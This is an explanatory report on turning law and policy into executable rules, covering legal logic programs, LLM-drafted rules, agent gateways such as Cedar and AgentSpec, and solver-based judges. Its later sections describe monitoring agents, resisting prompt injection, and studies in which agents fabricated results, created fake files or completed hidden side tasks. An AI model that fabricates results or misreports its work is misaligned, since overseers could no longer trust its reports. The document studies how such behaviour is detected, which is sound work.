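This reverses the Act's intended effect. The group addressed the problem by requiring a person to establish the inner negation. The program now asks whether the parents lacked citizenship and settlement, but only after someone has identified them both. Sergot and colleagues call this workable but not entirely satisfactory.

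The exercise also exposed a gap in the Act. If the parents turn up years later and neither qualified, the reason for the child's citizenship disappears, and the Act has no provision for that. Sergot and colleagues argue that such programs could help people draft laws as well as apply them. Home Office officials who had helped draft the Act made a similar observation when they saw the program in January 1984.

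### Language models as drafters

Writing 500 rules by hand is slow. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, describe a system in which language models draft the rules. All three are affiliated with Aethis, the company that develops the system, so they have a commercial interest in the results. Aethis is trying out the system in UK immigration work, where it prepares assessments for solicitors, who make the decisions.

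The process has five steps:

1. Software collects the statute and official guidance, and labels each passage.
2. A language model writes rules in a restricted language and cites the label of the passage behind each one.
3. A program looks up the cited passage and attaches a quotation. If the citation is missing or invalid, the program picks the most similar passage, which may be the wrong one.
4. Subject experts supply test cases with the correct outcomes. The rules must pass them before anyone uses them.
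5. A solver applies the finished rules to each applicant's facts.

Simpson and colleagues guarantee only the fifth step. A working citation proves that the passage exists, but the rule can still misstate it, as some rules in Amazon's logic checks did.

The system's main selling point is its handling of nested exceptions. Simpson and colleagues test this on an invented statute, the Spacecraft Crew Certification Act. To fly, a person needs 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt from this requirement unless the mission is orbital. Anyone with 1,000 hours is exempt regardless.

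Suppose a 62-year-old with 1,200 hours and no licence applies for an orbital mission. Each level reverses the result of the one before:

| Level | Applicant | Requirement met so far? |
|---|---|---|
| A: 500 hours and a licence | No licence | No |
| B: people of 60 or over are exempt | Aged 62 | Yes |
| C: orbital missions cancel exemption B | Orbital mission | No |
| D: people with 1,000 hours are always exempt | 1,200 hours | Yes |

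The solver doesn't go through the levels in order. It evaluates one formula, in which ∨ means "or":

A ∨ (B ∧ ¬C) ∨ D

For this applicant, A is false, B and C are true, and D is true. The middle part fails, but D alone is enough.

Aethis returns the verdict together with the logic and sources behind it. A solicitor might receive something like this record, in which the section number, quotation and version number are made up:

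| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Flight-readiness requirement met |
| Facts | Aged 62; 1,200 flight hours; no licence; orbital mission |
| Route that succeeded | D: 1,200 is at least 1,000 |
| Routes that failed | A: no licence. B: cancelled because the mission is orbital |
| Source for D | Section 7(4): "A person with 1,000 flight hours need not satisfy this section." |
| Rules used | Version 12 |

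The solicitor can compare rule D with the quotation, check the hours against the applicant's logbook and run version 12 again. But if the language model overlooked an exception in section 30, the record would not show the omission. MYCIN's rule traces also did not show what its rules had left out.

### Two hundred and twenty-five cases

Simpson and colleagues tested whether language models can manage without the solver by giving them the text of the rules and the facts of each case. The 225 cases were divided into four sets. Two sets cover the knowledge of English and of life in the UK required for naturalisation, the process by which adults from abroad become British. The third uses the spacecraft statute, and the fourth uses an invented insurance policy for construction projects, with five levels of exceptions. The team ran the test in March 2026 and repeated parts of it in April, with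 16 more insurance cases.

| Set | Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life in the UK, March | 56 | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| English, March | 43 | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| Spacecraft, March | 68 | 61 | 62 | 68 |
| Spacecraft, April | 68 | 67 | 60 | not retested |
| Insurance, March | 58 | not tested | not tested | 56 |
| Insurance, April | 74 | 74 | 72 | 74 |

The solver agreed with the expected answer every time. So did GPT-5.4 on the spacecraft cases, and in April on the insurance cases too.

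In March, all of Opus 4.6's errors on the spacecraft cases were wrongful rejections. It rejected a 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence in all three runs, apparently because it treated exemption D as if it depended on age. Such mistakes are serious in immigration, where exemptions exist for people who can't use the standard route.

The team then told Opus 4.6 to consider each exemption independently and warned it about chains of exceptions. Wrongful rejections fell from seven to four, but the model approved 20 people it should have rejected, including some with 499 flight hours. Its accuracy fell from 90% to about 65%, or 44 of the 68 cases. GPT-5.4 made only one mistake with the same instructions, so they don't cause these errors in every model. Simpson and colleagues tested only one revised prompt this way. They announced a comparison of three others but had not run it by July 2026.

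The life-in-the-UK set was a very weak test, because a program that approved every applicant would have scored 95%. An applicant qualifies by passing an exam, being under 18 or at least 65, having a medical exemption, or benefiting from an official's discretion. The 56 cases cover every combination of these facts for seven ages, and only three should end in rejection.

### Marking with the same answer key

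The solver's perfect score is weak evidence that it applies the law correctly. For the life-in-the-UK cases, a short program calculated the expected answers from the eligibility formula that the team had written for this set. If the team had mistakenly set the upper age limit at 60, the solver would have wrongly exempted a 64-year-old, but the answer key would have contained the same error and the score would still have been 56 out of 56.

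Simpson and colleagues openly describe the result as agreement with their own rules. It shows that the solver runs rules correctly, but provides no evidence that the rules match the law. It also does not test drafting by language models, because the team did not use them to write the rules for these four sets.

The English cases are better evidence because Lisa Doake, an immigration solicitor with over twenty years' experience, wrote them, and the team checked the answers by hand against official guidance. For the spacecraft statute, GPT-5.4, a competing system, was given only the text of the statute, not the team's rules, and gave the same answer as those rules in all 68 cases. This is the most useful evidence for that statute because it makes a serious mistranslation less likely, although a person and a language model can misread a sentence in the same way.

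The team wrote 20 harder cases, and the solver again matched all the expected answers, as did GPT-5.4 at low reasoning effort. GPT-5.4 at its default setting and two Claude models missed one or two each, and all three missed the same insurance case. Builders on a £200 million project had damaged sound work to reach a defective part. The policy normally excludes such damage but restores cover for projects of £100 million or more. The expected answer was still "not covered", because the damage wasn't a consequence of the part's failure, so an earlier condition blocked the claim.

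Simpson and colleagues count this as a mistake by the models and note that the policy document's commentary describes this exact gap in cover. They may be right, but a lawyer for the builders could reply that people who cut through a wall to reach a faulty pipe almost never do damage *as a consequence* of the pipe's failure. On the team's reading, the clause for large projects would restore very little. Paul Simpson, who is not a lawyer, wrote the original insurance cases and their answers, and no insurance specialist had validated them. The solver can't settle the dispute because it has only the team's reading.

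### Same name, different answers

In March, the team ran each of Opus 4.6's seven failed spacecraft cases ten times, and all 70 answers were wrong. In April, the model failed only one case in the whole set, although the prompt, test software and model name were the same and nobody had announced a new version.

This is good evidence that something changed on the provider's side, because 70 errors are too consistent to be chance. The other changes are weaker evidence. Sonnet 4.6 lost two spacecraft cases and GPT-5.4 gained two insurance cases, which could be chance. The team's own software had also produced misleading results before. The team once scored an older model, GPT-5.3, at 27% on some insurance cases, then found that the software had been cutting off answers and corrected the score to 64%. It also withdrew a GPT-5.4 result that it could not reproduce.

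An improvement in a model can cause an auditor as much trouble as a decline. Suppose an agency had used Opus 4.6 to reject a veteran pilot in March. An outsider who re-ran the case in April would probably have got an approval and could not have told whether the agency had made a mistake or the model had changed, so the decision would not be auditable. Auditors could no longer re-run cases on GPT-5.3 at all, because OpenAI had withdrawn the model name.

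Explicit rules solve this problem if somebody keeps the old versions. Simpson and colleagues argue that their system confines any change in a language model to the drafting stage, where people can test the new rules before using them. That holds for the 225 cases, in which the solver received structured facts such as "age: 62". In practice, somebody has to extract those facts from letters, certificates and forms. If a language model extracts them, a silent change in the model can alter a decision even if the rules stay the same.

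### Nine tests from outside

The best evidence for the system comes from LegalBench, a public collection of legal tasks written by other people. Language models drafted the rules, Sonnet 4.6 extracted the facts from the text of each case, and the solver applied the rules. Simpson and colleagues chose three tasks, such as deciding whether evidence counts as hearsay, because they suited the system, and picked six more at random. Most of the random tasks involve deciding whether a text contains a certain kind of clause.

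| | Three chosen tasks (99 cases) | Six random tasks (850 cases) | All nine (949 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 with rules and solver | 97.0% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Sonnet 4.6 alone | 75.8% | 93.6% | 91.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 88.9% | 93.1% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 89.9% | 59.5% | 62.7% |

Over all nine tasks, the system's lead over each model was statistically significant. On the random tasks, its lead over the two Claude models was about one percentage point and could be due to chance.

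GPT-5.4's poor result is misleading. On one task, it answered "yes" to 304 of 308 questions when the prompt included the standard worked examples. Without them, its score on the held-back questions for that task rose from 54% to 93%, still below the system's 97%.

Part of the system's large lead on the chosen tasks may come from its hints rather than the solver. While adjusting the hints for those tasks, the team had seen the questions it later used for scoring. The models working alone got the standard LegalBench prompts without these hints.

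Even so, explicit rules probably help when a question has several parts. On hearsay, they raised Sonnet 4.6 from 77% to 90%. The stronger Opus 4.7 rose only from 83% to 86%, although both models gained six points on another task. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, so the same gaps may not remain. The system got 49 of the 949 cases wrong. Its solver makes no mistakes in logic, so those errors came from the rules or from reading the facts.

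### No vehicles in the park

All these tests assume that the rules determine a right answer to each question. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave a famous counterexample, a ban on vehicles in a park. The ban plainly covers a car, but the rule itself can't settle whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a child's toy car. Hart called this feature of general terms "open texture". The British Nationality Act contains many such terms, including "good character", "reasonable excuse" and "sufficient knowledge of English".

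Adding more rules doesn't remove the difficulty. If "vehicle" is defined as "anything with wheels that carries a person", the ban covers wheelchairs, and an exception for medical devices means someone has to decide what counts as a medical device. People have to consider what the rule is for to decide whether it should ban wheelchairs, as with MYCIN's rule against tetracycline.

Philip Leith, who published an attack on logic programming in law in 1986, thinks Hart conceded far too much in holding that most cases are clear and that doubt arises at the edges. In *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System* (2010), Leith argues that law has no agreed core for a programmer to write down. He says lawyers develop their positions by arguing against each other, over the facts as well as the meaning of the statute, and he ridicules the idea of two parties waving rival printouts at a judge. For an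 earlier book, he and John Morison interviewed barristers, who valued knowledge of procedure more than of legal rules. One told them that the outcome of almost every case depended on the judge.

The insurance dispute fits Leith's description well, because each side could express its reading in flawless logic. But barristers mostly see cases that people think are worth disputing, so their experience is weak evidence about cases like Peter's. He was born in Britain to a British father, and nobody is likely to contest his citizenship.

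Leith also maintains that legal expert systems failed because they did not meet lawyers' needs, and that the ones people call successful are "not much different from a list of boxes to tick". That is a serious criticism of a program meant to replace a barrister, but less so of one that helps a caseworker check whether an applicant qualifies for an exemption, since a reliable list of boxes may be exactly what the caseworker wants.

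### Leaving "good character" to a person

Sergot and colleagues, who never claimed to simulate legal reasoning, wrote a program that left vague terms undefined and gave conditional answers, such as that Peter is a citizen "if he is of good character". They treated official discretion similarly. One section of the law lets the Secretary of State extend a twelve-month limit to six years in special circumstances, so they wrote a second rule with the longer limit and the extra condition that the Secretary of State has agreed to it.

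This meets the objection that the program is presented as making judgments it can't make, but it matters a good deal who answers the question. COHUBICOL's *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)*, an assessment by a research project on computational law, points out that only courts and tribunals can settle what such terms mean. If an applicant decides that her own character is good, the program may reach a conclusion that no court would accept.

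The rules settle more of the decision for some routes to citizenship than for others. They settle nearly all of Peter's case, because it depends on dates, places and his parents' status, and a person only has to supply documents.

Naturalisation is very different. The Act requires every adult applicant to be of good character, so the rules can never approve anybody without a human judgment. They can show that an applicant has failed another requirement, but sometimes even that isn't final. In 12 of the 56 life-in-the-UK cases, the applicant is of working age and hasn't passed the exam, and the outcome depends entirely on the medical exemption or an official's discretion. The solver receives each of these as a plain "true" or "false". (The cases are combinations of facts, not a sample of applicants, so this doesn't mean that a fifth of real decisions depend on discretion.)

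The layer is still useful here. It can remind an official of an exemption that Opus 4.6 would have missed, and it separates the points a person decided from those that followed from the rules. But a solicitor who wants to challenge a refusal needs one entry explained, "good character: false". The rule trace accurately records what the solver did but omits the official's reasoning, which decided the case. An official could have written "false" out of prejudice, and every other line of the record would be correct.

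### Writing the law for the computer

Governments can reduce the need for judgment by replacing vague terms with ones that a clerk or a computer can check. In 1986, Sergot and colleagues listed "sufficient knowledge of English" as a vague phrase. The 2026 benchmark represents it as 12 facts, drawn from official guidance, about things like nationality, language certificates and degrees. The solver and the three stronger models got every case right.

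Some governments want to go further and write the executable version while they draft the law. According to Simpson and colleagues, official programmes in New Zealand, France and Germany have supported this approach, known as Rules as Code, since 2020. Drafters there build decision trees with visual tools, but the trees grow quickly as exceptions multiply. Kowalski has continued to work on a textual alternative. *Logical English for Legal Applications*, which he wrote with Dávila and Calejo, presents a restricted form of English that a computer can run as a logic program, so people can read the same text that the computer runs.

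Drafting the law and the code together lets the drafters settle questions that a later programmer would have to guess at, such as what happens when an abandoned baby's parents turn up. It also moves the judgment about what should count from the official who meets the applicant to the drafter. If a rule accepts only a current English certificate, a fluent speaker whose certificate expired last month fails, even if the official has just spent half an hour talking to her in English.

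## Checking what AI agents do against written policy

In the immigration system, the solver only prepares an assessment, and a solicitor makes the decision. An AI agent is a language model that can call tools, meaning programs that send emails, change records or move money, and it may act without waiting for anyone. When a customer reports that a $750 product arrived broken, a shop's AI agent can issue the refund itself. The shop therefore needs to check the refund before the tool runs, or at least be able to reconstruct afterwards what happened.

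### A $750 refund at the gateway

Amazon's service for checking agents' actions against written policy has been generally available since March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A gateway between the agent and its tools intercepts each call and checks it against permission rules, much as a shield checks a game-playing agent's moves. Customers can write the rules in Cedar, Amazon's open-source permission language, or write them in English and have the service translate them into Cedar.

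AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the example of a refund tool that only a user called John may use, for refunds of "$500 or less". Here is what happens when John's agent asks for $750:

| | Content |
|---|---|
| Request | process_refund: order 12346, amount 750, reason "Defective product" |
| Rule (shortened) | permit process_refund when username == "John" && amount < 500 |
| Verdict | Deny |
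| Log entry | Error: true. "Policy evaluation denied due to no determining policies" |

The request comes from AWS sample code. The log message comes from *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy*, a blog post by the consultancy Classmethod that shows what a denied call produced in the December 2025 preview version.

"No determining policies" means that no rule permitted the call. Cedar denies everything by default, so it can refuse a refund without a rule, and the log then has no rule to show. The message would be the same if somebody other than John had asked for $20. An auditor who wants the reason needs the full request and the rules in force that day. The shop could instead write the limit as a "forbid" rule, so that each refusal has a specific rule behind it. A forbid rule also overrides every permit, so a colleague who later adds a broader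 permit can't lift the limit by accident.

The rule in the table also contains a mistake. The English limit is "$500 or less", but the Cedar version has "< 500", so the gateway refuses a refund of exactly $500. Amazon's automatic analysis would probably miss this. *Prove It, Part 2* (Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues, 2026) says the analysis looks for problems such as rules that allow everything, deny everything or have no effect, and this rule does none of those. Cedar also validates each rule against a schema, the fixed vocabulary that rules may use (*AutoCedar*, 2026), but this catches a misspelled "amount", not a missing equals sign. A single test with a $500 refund would reveal the error.

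A shop can try out a new rule in log-only mode, in which the gateway evaluates the rule without enforcing it. AWS reports the results in separate traces and metrics. Classmethod found that the ordinary log entries in the preview looked identical whether the rule would have allowed or denied the call.

Buliani and colleagues at AWS write that such rules hold even if the agent reasons incorrectly or falls for prompt injection, where text that the agent reads contains hidden instructions. This is true of the refund limit as long as every refund goes through the gateway. The agent chooses the amount, but the gateway checks it and the tool pays that same amount. The gateway does not check whether the customer deserves the money. The agent itself filled in the text "defective product", and the rule would let John's agent refund $499 for a product that works perfectly.

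### Asking a person instead of refusing

Refusing the $750 outright may also be wrong, because the product may really be broken. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, offer a rule language with more possible responses. A refund rule could look like this:

- **Trigger:** the agent is about to call process_refund.
- **Check:** the amount is over $500.
- **Response:** ask a person to approve it.

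AgentSpec can also stop the agent, run a preset action, or tell the model about the violation and have it plan again. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, and the rule requires confirmation unless the recipient is a verified family member, because the user may know more than one Bob. Unlike Cedar, AgentSpec allows actions by default and intervenes only when a check matches, so an action that nobody thought of goes ahead.

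The team tested the language on three kinds of agent. One, which writes and runs code, received 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories. It tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs. In two categories, the agent's programs didn't contain the flaw it had been told to include, so there was nothing to flag. Without those categories, the rules flagged about 91% of the programs. The researchers then inspected the flagged programs and let about one in six run because they were harmless.

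Without the rules, a simulated household robot carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions in a category. With the rules on, it carried out none, and the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 59% to 54%. A self-driving system obeyed traffic law in all eight scenarios where it had previously broken the law.

People had written these rules for the hazards in the tests, so the results show that the language can express and enforce such rules but provide little evidence about hazards nobody listed. When OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, wrote the rules instead, they flagged 87% of the risky code, caught 71% of the household hazards and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) replayed recorded agent runs through three default AgentSpec rules, which covered deleting files, sending data out and opening system files. None of the three had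 a predicate for the failures in those runs, such as an agent drifting from its role or rewriting its goal.

### Narrow questions for small models

Suppose a shop's policy allows refunds above $500 only for a defect reported within 30 days. It also requires the agent to hand the conversation to a person after the customer raises the same unresolved problem three times. A program can compare the dates, but somebody has to read the messages to tell whether the customer is describing a defect or a change of mind, and whether the third complaint is about the same problem as the first.

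*SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) turns the policy into a program. Small language models answer narrow questions such as "Does this message describe a defect?", ordinary functions extract dates and amounts, and Python code combines the answers. For the $750 refund, the rule trace might read "defect: yes; days since delivery: 12; times raised: 1; refund allowed". If the shop instead gave a large model the policy and the conversation and asked for a verdict, it would have no rule trace.

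A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the program in advance:

1. It starts with a single question, whether the conversation complies with the whole policy.
2. It runs the program on examples with known verdicts. For each mistake, it works backwards to the answer or the line of code responsible, and revises it.
3. Further model calls invent cases in which the program probably departs from the policy.
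4. A teacher model reads the full policy and labels each new case without seeing the intended answer. The case joins the examples only if the two agree.
5. The process repeats for up to eight rounds.

Mazza and Levi tested SCOPE on four tasks. The table gives accuracy with GPT-5.4 nano as the small model, except in the last row, which measures how much the chosen tiles overlap with the correct ones. AFlow is a rival method that also searches for multi-step programs. GPT-5.5 read each policy in full, with high reasoning effort.

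| Task | Small model, plain prompt | Small model, AFlow | Small model, SCOPE | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit an automated critic of fitness messages | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Decide whether a support agent escalated correctly | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Check a plan at the end of a long agent record | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Find the dashboard tiles a user means | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

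Across three small models, SCOPE scored best or tied for best in 10 of 12 comparisons. The programs also worked on other models without changes. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash answering the questions, SCOPE beat GPT-5.5 on the escalation and dashboard tasks and lost to it on the other two.

The difference in consistency was larger. When the researchers ran the dashboard task five times, the result changed at least once in 5–7% of cases with SCOPE on two open models, compared with 37% for GPT-5.5 and 26% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Consistency matters to a shop because two customers with the same complaint should get the same answer. But if the teacher model misreads the 30-day limit, the finished program can apply the wrong limit every time. Mazza and Levi acknowledge that correctness depends on the teacher's reading.

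*PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) divides the work similarly, but to review contracts rather than agents. One company rule flags a confidentiality agreement if it allows more than ten days to confirm spoken disclosures in writing. A language model answers true-or-false questions about the relevant clause, and the solver Z3 applies the rule. The test paired 95 guidelines with five agreements, and the company's lawyers verified the correct answer for all 475 pairs.

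PolicyGuard judged 93.4% of cases correctly, but approving everything would have scored 86.5%. Its F1 score for finding violations, a more informative measure, was 73.7, compared with 42.9 for the best of four prompts given to the same model, GPT-4.1. Across ten runs, 97% of its decisions stayed the same.

Much of the improvement came from clearer rules, and a company could get that part of the benefit without a solver. During the system's construction, a language model rewrote each guideline to describe the effect the company wanted to avoid instead of particular wordings. When GPT-4.1 received these rewritten rules in its prompt along with the original policy, its accuracy rose from 76.1% to 84.4%, almost halfway to PolicyGuard's score.

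### Is a solver immune to persuasion?

A reviewer that is itself a language model may believe a convincing but false account of what an agent did. Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *FORMALJUDGE*, propose a reviewer that they describe as having "immunity to persuasive manipulation". It checks the record of an agent's actions as follows:

1. A language model splits the user's instructions into separate facts to establish, such as the amount refunded, the price of the order and whether the product was defective.
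2. A parser reads the facts that are already in structured records, here the amount and the price.
3. A language model works out the others from the relevant part of the record.
4. The system writes the conditions in Dafny, a language for proving programs correct, and Z3 determines whether the facts satisfy them.

For the refund, the condition might be:

amount ≤ price ∧ defective

If the facts are "750", "750" and "false", the solver reports a violation, however well the agent justified the refund.

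The team compared this with ordinary model judges on records from seven agents, using Claude Opus 4.5 as the language model in every method. The figures are averages over the agents.

| Benchmark | Model judge | Judge that writes Python checks | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench: safe use of tools | 59.9% | 66.4% | 76.2% |
| VitaBench: food orders, shops and travel | 66.2% | 69.8% | 74.8% |
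| Deceivers: agents that make up results | 65.4% | 74.7% | 93.7% |

FormalJudge had the highest score for every agent on every benchmark. In a separate test, a judge with 7 billion parameters detected deception more than 90% of the time in agents with 72 billion parameters. But the answers counted as correct came from a vote among three leading models, including Claude Opus 4.5. The scores therefore measure agreement with other language models, and people might have disagreed with the vote.

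The claim of immunity holds for step 4. Z3 receives only a list of facts and conditions, so the agent's explanation can't affect how Z3 checks them. In step 3, however, a language model reads text, some of which the agent or the customer wrote. If that model wrongly labels the product defective, Z3 will correctly prove from that label that the refund was allowed. Zhou and colleagues trace most of the remaining errors to the models that split up the instructions and extract the facts. Their results are good evidence that narrow questions make a judge harder to mislead, but they don't show that it is immune.

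The other designs differ in the same respect:

| Design | Where the facts come from | What applies the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar gateway | The user's login and the tool call | Cedar's engine |
| AgentSpec | Functions written in Python | AgentSpec's engine |
| SCOPE | Small language models and ordinary functions | Python code |
| PolicyGuard | A language model reading the contract | Z3 |
| FormalJudge | A parser and a language model | Z3 |

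As with Z3, persuasive wording doesn't change how Python code or Cedar's engine applies a rule. The choice among them matters less than how many of the facts depend on somebody's account of events. The shop can take the delivery date from the courier and the price from the order. If staff also inspect returned products, whether a product counts as "defective" no longer depends on how a model reads the customer's email.

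A wrong condition does as much damage as a wrong fact, and the paper's own illustration contains one. A user wants a trip to Paris in which the hotel booking starts on the day the flight arrives. As with Amazon's $500 limit, the error is a single comparison sign. The formula only requires check-in to be on or after the arrival date, so it would approve a booking that started four days after the traveller landed.

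### Three payments of $90

Suppose the shop's agent may refund up to $100 at a time and $250 a day without approval. It issues three refunds of $90 in one day. Each is under the $100 limit, but together they come to $270, which is over the daily limit. Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compositional Policy Violations* that a check on single steps cannot catch this, however much it is improved. The figures come from their example about office supplies.

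A gateway that checks only the current request cannot distinguish the third refund of the day from the first, so any rule it applies must block both or allow both.

Kurady and colleagues describe four such violations, none of which involves an agent trying to get around the rules. All the examples except the purchases come from insurance.

| Violation | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative sum violation | Three purchases of $90 each, with a daily limit of $250 | Add a check on the running total |
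| Threshold laundering | A manager must see accounts with losses above $250,000. The check finds $210,000, and a later document adds $75,000 | Check again before the final decision |
| Authority creep | A file with three or more problems goes to a senior reviewer. This one has four, but three separate steps each remove one | Recount from the original evidence |
| Context collapse | Five facts bear on a decision. After several summaries, the reviewer sees one of them | Go back to the original file |

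Authority creep is the hardest to recognise because some of the removals may be justified. Deleting a duplicate record corrects an error, but deciding that a discrepancy in floor area is too small to matter is a judgment call, and nobody authorised that step to decide who reviews the file.

The examples are invented, and the paper doesn't measure how often such violations happen. It cites one experiment on summaries, by Lee and co-workers, in which a single round of compression cut the share of facts that give context for other facts from 25% to 9%. In the insurance example, the summaries keep a loss of $180,000 but drop the words "under investigation". Similarly, a shop's agent could pass on "customer reports defect" but leave out "after using the product for a year".

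Cedar keeps no record of earlier requests. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes it as "stateless by design" and calls this a limitation when the order of an agent's actions matters. Amazon has since added rules about earlier events, written in a language called Dogwood. Its operators check whether something happened within a given period, how often it happened, and what the running total is (InfoQ, 2026). One example from AWS permits a transfer only to an account the agent has looked up within the past hour.

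A rule with a running total would stop the third refund if it covers the right period and the right events. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, these rules use the history of a single session. If each customer's conversation is a separate session, the shop has to keep its daily total elsewhere. The rule should also count refunds when the agent requests them, because a total of completed payments leaves out those still in progress.

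For the other violations, Kurady and colleagues recommend a detector that keeps the complete record and recalculates each quantity from the original evidence. They acknowledge that it can't recover evidence that an earlier step deleted, and that if a language model decides again whether a discrepancy matters, it may repeat the first model's mistake. They also note that rereading the original file to check a summary can take nearly as much work as making the whole decision by hand.

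### Auditing from a ledger

A shop may also adopt a rule after the conversations it covers have taken place. Suppose that in December it wants to know which conversations since June ended in refunds totaling more than $100. Having a model reread every conversation for each new rule is expensive. *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which one model reads each record once and writes a ledger, a factual account of what the agent did. This model has no information about which rules will come later. For every new rule, a second model reads only the ledger and gives a suspicion score from 1 to 10.

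The team tested this on 900 recorded agent runs with eight sets of policies. They scored each method by AUC, the chance that a run that broke a rule scores higher than one that didn't, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5. A model with 12 billion parameters did at least as well with ledgers as with the full records on all eight sets, and significantly better on four. On policies that combine several facts, in runs where half of the agents had completed a hidden side task, it scored 0.777 with ledgers. The same model scored 0.706 when rereading the full records, and a model with 31 billion parameters scored 0.713.

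In those runs, writing the ledger and using it to check eight policies took about 45,000 to 50,000 tokens (pieces of words) per run, compared with 240,000 for rereading. For a single policy, the ledger used slightly more tokens than rereading.

A plain prose ledger was better for auditing than one with seven fixed sections because it left out fewer details. In a check of 611 actions, the prose version recorded the recipient, amount or file next to the action 71% of the time, compared with 30% for the version with fixed sections. In one case, the version with fixed sections combined ten purchases into one line and left out the amount.

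The shop's question about refund totals is one of the harder ones. In customer-service records, the larger model reading the full text did better than the ledgers on a set of two policies, one about totals above $100 and one about changes to several orders. Ledgers also did worse when the evidence was in long computer outputs or in the wording of a message, and some did not record whether the user or the agent had taken an action.

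Language models write and read these ledgers, so a ledger is not a rule trace, and any fact the writing model omits is missing from every later check. Nagarajan and colleagues advise organisations to keep the full records as well. For a rule as exact as "more than $100 in total", a short program that adds up the logged refunds may be the best choice. The researchers used such scripts to work out the correct answers for the eight sets but did not test compiled rules as a competing method.

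### Three questions for an auditor

*Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation*, the agenda for regulated industries introduced earlier, gives three questions to expect from an auditor. These questions also apply to the $750 refund.

| Question | Source of the answer | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Why this step, at this point? | The process rules that decide which steps come next | Faithful, if the rules really control the order |
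| On what evidence? | The language model's own account | May not match what influenced the model |
| Were the constraints met? | The record of each check | An outsider can re-run it, but it depends on the facts supplied |

A gateway alone settles only the last question. It can block a refund, but the model still decides whether to propose one, so no rule explains why the agent chose a refund over a replacement. The agenda proposes that a formal model of the process should determine which steps are available at each point, and that the language model should carry them out. In a drug factory, for instance, the process requires a severity rating after contamination, and the language model rates it "minor", "major" or "critical". A critical rating triggers a mandatory report to the regulator. If the model rates a critical case "minor", the step happens at the right time, the answer has the right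 format and every check passes, but nobody informs the regulator. The agenda is a position paper, and nobody has shown that the full design works in practice.

The warning about models' own accounts rests on a single study from 2023, but later evidence supports it. Zhou and colleagues took their deception benchmark from 2025 experiments by Guo and co-workers, in which agents that couldn't complete a task often made up the result. Some created fake files or wrote coherent but false reasoning instead of admitting failure. In Kim and colleagues' logic-puzzle experiment, one model's final answer contradicted its written reasoning. These findings show that an auditor can't treat "I approved the refund because the photo showed a crack" as a record of what happened, though they don't show how often such failures would occur at a refund desk.

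The tool log can confirm part of that statement, because it shows whether and when the agent opened the photo. It doesn't show whether the photo affected the decision, but the auditor can test that by removing the photo and running the agent again. One repeat is not enough, because the agent's decision may change even when the input doesn't, as GPT-5.5's did on more than a third of the dashboard cases. The auditor has to run the agent many times with the photo and many times without it, then compare how often each version ends in a refund.

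## Credit refusals: reason codes and the right to an explanation

In the United States, someone who has been refused a loan can get a short list of reasons, such as "length of credit history" or "recent applications for credit". Each phrase, called a reason code, stands for a factor that the lender considered, but the applicant can't rerun the lender's model to see what would change the decision. Congress created the duty to give reasons in 1976, so lenders have used a fixed vocabulary to explain learned scores to the public for decades.

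### Points lost on a scorecard

The traditional credit model is a scorecard, which awards points for each factor and adds them up. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) describes how lenders learn the points from old accounts. For example, if people who use more than 80% of their card limit make up 30% of those who defaulted and 10% of those who repaid, the "weight of evidence" for this group is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. A formula fitted to the same accounts then determines how much card use counts relative to other factors.

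Suppose the pass mark is 200 and Mr Novak scores 130. To find the main reason, the lender compares his points with an average, but it has to decide whose average to use. The figures here are invented:

| Factor | Mr Novak | Applicants who just passed | His shortfall | All applicants | His shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 60 | 20 | 72 | **32** |
| Card use | 25 | 50 | **25** | 52 | 27 |
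| Recent applications | 30 | 47 | 17 | 48 | 18 |
| Length of credit history | 35 | 44 | 9 | 46 | 11 |
| Total | 130 | 201 | 71 | 218 | 88 |

The applicant's main problem is card use when he is compared with people who barely passed, but payment history when he is compared with all applicants, because those who barely passed also had patchy payment records. A letter that listed both factors would not show this difference. On a scorecard with more factors, the choice of which group's average to compare him with could also change which factors the letter lists.

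Both methods are legal. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires specific principal reasons, and a lender can't just cite its internal policy or a failure to reach the qualifying score. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal consumer regulator, publishes the official interpretation. This document, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, gives the two comparisons as examples and accepts any other method with substantially similar results. It also sets out what the reasons must contain:

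- They must accurately describe factors that the lender actually scored.
- They must include every principal factor, even one with no obvious link to creditworthiness, such as the age of a car.
- They need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough.
- More than four are unlikely to help.

A scorecard decides by adding up points, so a list of the points an applicant lost accurately reflects the decision. But the word "principal" in "principal reasons" can be read in more than one way, like "vehicle" in the rule banning vehicles from the park.

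### When factors have no fixed points

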